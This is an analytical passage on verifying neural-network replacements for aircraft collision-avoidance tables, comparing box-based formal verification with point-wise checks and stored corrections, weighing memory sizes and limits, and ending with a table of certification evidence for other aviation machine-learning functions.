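Collision avoidance is easier in one respect, because engineers can calculate the right advice in advance. They model an encounter as a Markov decision process, which accounts for how each manoeuvre may change the situation, and store a score for every manoeuvre in every listed situation. The tables are too large for current avionics. One table for the drone system still exceeds 2 GB after being shrunk by a factor of about 180, while a recent flight management computer has 512 MB of memory. Networks can replace most of the table, but some of their answers will be wrong.

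In 2021 Damour and colleagues introduced the Safety Net, which backs up the network with stored corrections, as Christensen and colleagues describe. Damour's team divided the range of inputs into boxes and used formal verification tools to check whether the network's possible advice in each box was consistent with the table. If the tools could not confirm this, the team stored the table's answer for that box.

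This proof covers every point inside a box, including those between the table's entries. But the study fixed the time to closest approach at zero and gave each aircraft a single speed, which left 304,000 boxes. The two best designs agreed with the table about 95% to 96% of the time. Their networks took up 122 and 218 MB, while the stored answers took up less than 0.2 MB.

Christensen and colleagues use more of the table but check individual points instead of boxes. In the sizes below, one MiB is slightly more than a million bytes:

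| | Horizontal manoeuvres | Vertical manoeuvres |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Points checked | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Points the networks get wrong | about 7,500 | about 810,000 |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The team deliberately trained each network on all of its data points. Memorization, usually a fault, is the aim here because every input the system can look up is already in the data. After the corrections, the error at these points is zero however often each occurs in service, so even a poor network would meet the generalization objective, though it would need more stored corrections.

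The saving in memory is less convincing. Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 GiB or more that a table-based system needs, but that system covers a far larger problem. For their reduced models, a plain list with one byte of advice per point would take about 2 MiB for horizontal manoeuvres and 35 MiB for vertical ones. Both lists are smaller than the corresponding Safety Nets and need no neural network. The team expects that more compact storage would shrink the vertical system to about 20 MiB, which is smaller than the one-byte list but larger than a list with half a byte per point.

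Networks could be more useful at full scale. Christensen and colleagues estimate that each part of the full horizontal system would have about 1.2 billion points. At the 20 microseconds per input they measured on a workstation, checking all of them would take less than seven hours. If the network still got 0.35% wrong, the corrections would take about 55 MB in compact form, compared with 1.2 GB to store every point at one byte each. But 40 parts would need about 2.2 GB, several times the memory of the flight management computer. Nobody knows yet whether small networks would do as well on the more complicated table.

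Values between those listed in the table are another weakness. The original software interpolates between the table's scores, but this Safety Net rounds to the nearest listed bearing. The listed bearings are 9° apart, so rounding can change another aircraft's bearing by up to 4.5°, which shifts its assumed position about 3,100 feet sideways at a range of 40,000 feet. Christensen and colleagues leave a guarantee for the values in between to future work, although Damour's boxes already provide one for a small part of the problem.

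The reduced models also leave out much of real flight. The horizontal model fixes both aircraft's speed at 200 feet per second, while the full standard allows up to about 1,000. The vertical model stops at climb and descent rates of 6,000 feet per minute instead of 10,000. Agreement with the table also does not guarantee that the advice prevents a collision. If the Markov model misrepresents how aircraft respond, or if a sensor reports the wrong position, the Safety Net will reproduce the table's unsuitable advice.

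A runway detector cannot use this method because even the small images in Daedalean's landing system have 49,152 colour values each, and no complete table of correct answers exists for such images.

| Function | Input to each network | Source of truth | Evidence | Error level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing guidance | 49,152 values | Human labels, GPS in flight | Validation images and 18 approaches | Median of 1.6 pixels near the training images, 17.3 on new runways |
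| Traffic detection | Camera image | Labelled images | Hazard assessment, without a public fault tree | Required: 10⁻⁷ per hour for an unannounced loss |
| Speech transcription | Sound recording | Written transcripts | Trials on Airbus and public data | Target: 10% of words |
| Damage inspection | Photograph | Human labels | Trials on Airbus and public data | Target: 5% to 10% |
| Horizontal collision avoidance | 3 values | Complete table | Check of all 2.15 million points | Zero at those points |
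| Vertical collision avoidance | 4 values | Complete table | Check of all 36.5 million points | Zero at those points |
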